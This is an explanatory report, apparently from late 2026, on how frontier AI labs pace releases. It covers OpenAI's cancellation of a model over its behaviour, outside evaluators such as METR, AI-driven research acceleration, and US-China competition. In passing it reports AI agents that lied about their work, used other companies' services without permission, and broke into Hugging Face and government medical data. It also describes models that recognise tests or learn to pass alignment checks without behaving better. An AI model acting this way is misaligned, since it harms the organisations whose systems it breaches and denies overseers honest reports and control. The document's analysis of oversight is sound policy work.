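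GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, the lower of the framework's two thresholds for automated AI research. The model could speed up the development of its successors, and its alignment scores were no better than September's. OpenAI released it seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour.

### Rivals, customers and investors

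Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published the risk report in which it judged that it did not need to pause. Axios called the contrast a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two. However, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own reported in late July. Both labs had slowed down that summer, but neither told the other's customers or investors at the time.

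Fried notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the model's "Critical" rating that same week. The company had been strengthening the safeguards since early August, and there is no public evidence that it cut this work short, although the timing of the release looks like a response to competition.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In November, OpenAI competed on price. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points in a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, collects the first reactions. The new model came second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking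 with 62 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, and cost about $4 per task compared with $26.54. But several well-known developers and commentators found it unreliable in practice, and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, saw no clear progress over its predecessor.

OpenAI later released a cheaper model that was close to the best, which suggests that a cancellation need not ruin a lab. It is unclear how many customers left in the meantime, or whether the extra safety training contributed to the disappointing first impressions.

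Jackson cites a fall in Asian chip stocks as a sign that investors disliked the talk about unsafe models. Axios reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another found them credible and useful.

### Restraint, publicity and who should decide

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI was willing to give something up. No known law or order required it, rivals were selling strong models, and the company had a conference the next day. The August pause is weaker evidence, since OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for a "Critical" model and the company had just suffered a public failure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still considered that pause a good sign. She sees pacing as giving a lab as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard.

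OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. An agent that lies about its work and uses other companies' services without permission is a bad product, and customers would soon have noticed. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Competition for staff and customers can therefore favour caution, at least when a model's faults are visible to its users. Such competition would do less to prevent the release of a model that is pleasant to work with but helps a few users cause great harm.

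Publicity may have influenced how OpenAI announced its decisions, but it is a poor explanation for two weeks of lost training and a cancelled flagship. Some people will suspect a stunt anyway, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and OpenAI was preparing to go public and had an interest in looking both powerful and responsible. But much of what it disclosed was embarrassing, including that it had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jackson, who expected the accusation, answers that investors were already reacting badly to safety concerns and that many people at the labs sincerely believe in the danger.

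Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1, but he wants governments, not OpenAI, to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not. He also considers OpenAI an unreliable source on its own failures. OpenAI did not tell officials for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data.

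Jackson's point concerns the models a company wants to release. A reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, which is true but doesn't address that point. OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, set the standard and judged the results. Outsiders had some influence, as SecureBio's finding shows, but they could not have stopped either release.

A government would also have found the decision difficult. The US government had shown in June that it could withdraw a model without explaining why, and there is no agreed measure of how much deception is acceptable in an AI agent. An official with the power to block GPT-6.2 would have seen alignment scores close to those of a model already on sale, and would have had good reason to doubt both sets of scores. But the official could have demanded the results for GPT-6.1 and compared them with those for GPT-6.2 to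 see how much OpenAI had fixed in seven weeks.

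## Outside evaluators and what they can check

SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to fix a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but OpenAI decided how long SecureBio could test the model, which versions it saw and what to do about the results. Labs also let outsiders in by two other routes. A reviewer can read a company's own risk report and judge whether the evidence supports it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months, with access similar to an employee's. In 2026, the three arrangements typically worked like this:

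| | Short test of a finished model | Review of a risk report | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, sometimes without its outer safeguards | The report, plus whatever else the company agrees to share | Offices, internal tools and records |
| Timing | Days or weeks before release | Often months after staff or customers began using the models | Continuous, including during training |
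| Independence | The company sets the dates and supplies the model | The company picks the reviewer and writes the argument | The company picks the evaluators and can end the arrangement |
| Right to publish | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement, which may include a company veto | Conclusions without a veto, but the company can redact details |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

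### What a test of the finished model misses

A short test works well when a tester can settle the question by using the model. For example, SecureBio asked for help with evading biological screening and checked whether the model gave any. Testers learn much less this way about what happened earlier inside the lab. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so a tester who received only the public version would probably have found nothing wrong. Similarly, nearly all the serious incidents in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview involved early versions that no customer received.

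If a lab's training rewards a model for passing alignment tests, the model may learn to pass them without becoming better behaved in general. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this point about the labs' published results (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). To tell whether the model's behavior improved in general or only on the tests, an evaluator needs to see the training tasks, the rewards and some earlier snapshots of the model.

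Outside evaluation is harder when models can recognise tests. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. An outside evaluator with only a few days has to invent scenarios, which a model can often recognise as artificial. Someone inside the company can also read records of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, although a capable model might assume that someone is always watching.

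METR has already gone somewhat beyond testing finished products. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR examined what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve any non-public evidence before METR published it.

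In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic served as outside testers for each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its alignment tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated criminals, including with drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

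A rival has the expertise to find faults and a reason to look hard for them. It may also exaggerate them, though in this case each company published some results favorable to the other. All the models tested were already on sale, so no release depended on the results, and both companies had released newer models by the time they published the results on 27 August. Mutual testing would also be hard to extend to training, because a lab would have to show its closest competitor how it builds its models.

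### Reviewing the company's own argument

A risk report sets out a company's evidence and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous well before it could automate all of the work.

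METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. By then customers had been using the model for about three months, so the review exposed the weak reasoning too late to affect the release.

The terms reviewers accept can also limit what they check and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. But when a company has a veto, readers can't tell from the published reviews whether it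 has blocked others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access for a second study that autumn. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. The answer helps in estimating how much time is left for safety testing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October, and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic supplied measurements from pretraining and RL, figures for computing power and staffing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual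 requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

The data included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

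METR's estimates compare the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same benchmarks, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

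The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A rate of 1.9 means the models gained almost as much in a year as they previously would have in two. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The much wider range in the third row comes from using other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure may be lower with other developers' models included either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

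The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with a nearly threefold one. METR settled on an estimate of about twofold, partly because of evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed. The estimate also applies only to tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. It is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

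METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring had mattered most. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

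In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. This is weak evidence, but it is compatible with a doubled pace. If an experiment takes five days to program and then five days to run, and AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the total falls from ten days to about 5.4, so the researcher finishes experiments not quite twice as fast.

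### What Anthropic redacted

According to the opening note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and show which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. But it could not always describe that evidence clearly, because some descriptions would have revealed the redacted information.

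Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions, since an account of how it doubled its pace might help every other lab do the same. But that reason could justify withholding almost anything of commercial value, and Anthropic decides what to withhold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore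 cannot check the finding most relevant to how much time is left for safety work. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without Anthropic having to give it to its competitors.

The study was also an easier test of Anthropic's openness than it looks, because many investors would welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public.

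METR criticized how the August risk report described AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The factor matters because Anthropic's policy also uses a doubled pace to define a "highly capable" model.

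METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, so the public learned of this doubt nearly four months after 15 July and five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress between 15 July and 5 November as it would once have made in eight months.

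### Embedded evaluators

Continuous access is meant to shorten this gap. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. A lab can't tell from a release date whether its rival has tested properly, but an evaluator inside the rival could confirm it without revealing technical secrets.

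Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. A bank's accounts can look healthy on the day of an inspection even if its lending is reckless, so supervisors also need to see how it makes decisions. They can examine confidential information that the bank would never show a competitor. However, they work for the state, and the bank can't choose them or send them away. The regulator can also order the bank to change its practices.

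Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive details. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

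The harshest criticism came the month before the team started. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit someone they have dated or lived with, would probably disqualify METR.

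The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome finding, and METR could then do little except tell the public. In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation, and a law could prevent the company from ending their access. The objection about staffing is less clear-cut. METR's autumn study took about 27 person-weeks, so six people could complete around ten like it in a year. That is enough to examine the largest questions, but far too little to follow the daily work of a company that has hired thousands of people.

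METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But an unpaid evaluator whose influence comes from its access to frontier labs still has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and a lab can choose the evaluator it expects to be most sympathetic. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, because METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and then received much more access. A regulator that assigned evaluators to labs would deal with the problem more reliably. The auditors required by the White House Accord do not solve it, because each company hires its own.

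Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. Making evaluators fully independent would not solve either problem. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy work at Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

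This objection applies much more to some questions than to others. An evaluator at Anthropic could check internal records to find out whether pretraining stopped for six weeks, which outsiders have doubted. They could also check whether monitoring was on during a training run, or whether the company reported all its incidents. Whether the next model is safe enough to train is still a matter of judgement. For that question, Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can dispute the evaluator's reading. Anthropic's redactions prevented this in November.

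### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

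OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and the researchers' letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

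In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three also deny leaking information to The Information. They say the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as openly as before. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI says an investigation found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, the company praised the researchers' work and denied punishing them for raising concerns. OpenAI did not answer questions about which policies they had broken, and nobody outside the company is known to have examined the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have sincerely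 believed he had permission and still broken a rule.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality. If evaluators or their contacts spread a lab's secrets, other labs will give outsiders less access. But the firings can also weaken outside evaluation, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the company's internal figures meant. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know why OpenAI fired Korbak may answer only the narrowest questions or send every reply to a lawyer first. An evaluator could then have full access to the company's systems and still not learn where to look.

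The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and the company agreed in its memo. OpenAI's staff will need to know what they may tell the auditors. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

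## Competition between the United States and China

American executives and officials often respond to proposals to slow down by saying that they expect China to continue anyway. This argument became more persuasive in January 2025, when a Chinese company's model nearly matched OpenAI's best public model. Evaluators can confirm that a lab has slowed down only if they work inside it, and no Chinese lab has publicly given outsiders such access.

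### DeepSeek R1 and the language of winning

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, salaries and chip purchases. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether labs would need so many of its chips.

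Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence of a rival changing a lab's schedule, but it is hard to tell which releases he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said two weeks earlier that it was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI also began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 did, and released two open-weight models in August. There is no public evidence that it shortened a safety test because of R1. Chinese companies hurried as well. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China was on holiday.

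President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The plan's measures include fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models and stricter enforcement of the limits on chip exports. The White House also promised research on controlling AI and government tests for cyber and weapons risks, but did not specify any result that should lead a lab to delay a release.

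In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when there is more enmity between competitors. A government increases that enmity when it treats a rival's success as a national defeat.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts measure the capability gap either by comparing test scores on the same date or by working out how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one.

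By one measure, the AI gap between the United States and China shrank quickly in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%.

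The percentage gap between American and Chinese models' test scores can shrink even if the delay between the two countries stays the same. Suppose the best American model scores 50 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 40, a shortfall of 20%. A year later, each country's best model has nearly mastered the test, and the scores are 97 and 94. The shortfall is now 3%, but the Chinese lab may still be just as many months behind, which only a harder test would reveal.

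Estimates in months avoid this problem, but they disagree. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought new American restrictions could widen the gap to nine months. Both estimates are compatible with Amodei's statement that American companies are usually at most six to twelve months ahead.

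All these figures compare models the public can use. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an American lab's internal models can be well ahead of its public ones, so the real American lead may be larger than the public one. Chinese labs could be holding back models too, though they have fewer chips to train and run them on.

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that some leading Chinese developers are cautious about whether China will pull ahead. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

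### The gap in computing

The difference in computing power is much larger, and people outside China have to estimate it from indirect evidence. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres. The data centre is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

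Cottier and Bye began with satellite photographs. AI chips need a lot of cooling, so the number, size and type of cooling units on a building's roof give an estimate of how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, about 286 megawatts in total. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that most of them were running. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

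Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* compares the chips at Horinger with American ones by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site as about 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

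ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion uses only a chip's peak number of operations per second. Slow memory, weak connections between chips or immature software can keep a data centre well below that peak, so the comparison may make Huawei's chips look better than they are.

One site is also a poor guide to a country's total capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at over 40% of the American total. But they counted power rather than AI chips, and many data centres do ordinary work such as storing files. They note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

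China has plenty of electricity for more data centres, but chips are its bottleneck. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the electricity supply as China's one advantage over the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei will produce will have about a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

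Chinese labs can come close to American labs in capability despite a shortage of chips, partly because training one model takes only a fraction of a country's computing power. They also use American chips, economise on computing power and learn from American models. The shortage affects them more when they serve millions of customers or run many experiments at once. It would matter most if AI took over much of the labs' research, because a lab's chips would then limit how many AI researchers it could run.

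### What open-weight releases change

Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) describes the reaction in July 2026 to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. A company outside China can run such a model on its own computers, without sending data to a Chinese firm, and usually pays much less than it would for an American model.

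Each such release makes a delay in the United States less useful. The American government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further. The release of a capable open model with weak safeguards could let OpenAI invoke its 2025 clause on careless rivals.

American companies are divided over open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarises a letter of 24 July organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that open models let outsiders find and fix faults, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better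 models than America's, though he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both sides' positions matched their commercial interests, since Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Opponents of slowing down argue that American labs are only months ahead and that Chinese labs would keep going if the American labs waited. They argue that the first superintelligence would then belong to an authoritarian state, which would also take fewer precautions. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

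If every American lab paused for six weeks, the United States would keep its lead over China on any of the current estimates, since six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead and about a sixth of a nine-month one. A year's halt would probably lose the lead if Chinese labs kept their pace. An individual American lab's most pressing competitors are usually other American labs. Anthropic, for example, is closer to OpenAI and Google than to DeepSeek, so they would overtake it first if it delayed.

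The evidence is too weak to conclude that China's leaders are racing for superintelligence. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and independence from foreign technology, and also warned of unprecedented risks.

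China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published three days after the American plan, calls for shared safety standards and a larger role for developing countries. It is also a bid for influence, since Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the same time, likely to be based in Shanghai. In China, companies must submit public chatbots to a security assessment and register them before launch. These checks focus heavily on political content, but they still limit Chinese labs' freedom to release models.

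The World Internet Conference report, written by Chinese and foreign contributors, gives a similar picture. It ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers. It describes the causes of catastrophic risk as poorly understood but still calls for tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down.

Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these documents. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. A government can also change its policy or keep a programme secret. The public record is therefore better evidence of a contest over technology, markets and independence, in which some companies aim for superintelligence, than of a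 race between states to build it first. However, if American officials act as though that race has begun, they give China's leaders a reason to join it.

### Whether export controls buy time

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and there is good evidence that this has slowed Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

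A shortage of memory now partly limits Huawei's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. If memory sets the limit, this implies about 1% without smuggling.

Political decisions could undo much of the effect of export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The administration allows H200 sales under licence, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build up their own chip industry. The usual objection to export controls is that they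 push China to become independent sooner. Bessent thinks China is still "probably many years behind".

Chinese labs have also found ways around the controls. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on China's growing dependence on Huawei, lists the main ones: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and using the outputs of American models. He writes that Washington and the American labs moved to block all of them in November, and that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

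A longer American lead over China makes the world safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety. If a law required every American lab to wait before releasing models, the labs could use part of that time for testing. Without such a law, they will probably use the extra months to compete with each other.

### How much American progress reaches China

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, further complicates the case for speed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some distillation is legitimate, and the signatories of the July letter defended the technique as widely used. Amodei wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations.

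How much a pause by American labs would shrink their lead depends on how much Chinese labs learn from American models. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American labs are six months ahead and all stop for three months. If Chinese labs depend only on their own work, the lead falls to three months. If half of their progress comes from copying new American models, they make only a month and a half of progress during the pause, and the lead falls to four and a half months. In practice, they could keep learning from older American models for a while, so they would slow down less at first. Similarly, when American labs speed up, the labs that copy them speed up too.

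Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. DeepSeek's R1 included real innovations that American labs studied, and the company published its methods, so ideas move in both directions.

Theft of a model's weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief would get the whole model at once. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise of security strong enough to keep governments out. If American labs can't protect their best models, building a more capable one early may just give it to China early. If a lab uses a pause to work on security, as Anthropic says it is doing with part of its current delay, the pause could therefore preserve more of the American lead than it loses.

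### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for the two countries to avoid a race without trusting each other. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI when the paper was published.

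If one state came close to building an AI that could automate AI research and leave every rival behind, the others would have a strong reason to stop it. They would risk permanent domination if that state kept control of the AI, and they might share in the catastrophe if it lost control. They would also be able to stop the project, because training depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or defend. They might start with spying and secret tampering, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this response would not try to build such an AI.

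Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this already describes the position of the major powers, but that making it stable will take work. They say states should make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that nobody attacks a harmless project. They oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, since China would notice it and respond. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and to strengthen American chip production.

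Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state may not see the decisive project in time, or may see one where none exists. Later evidence supports him. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger covers only the hardware and has a fourfold range. METR could give only a wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

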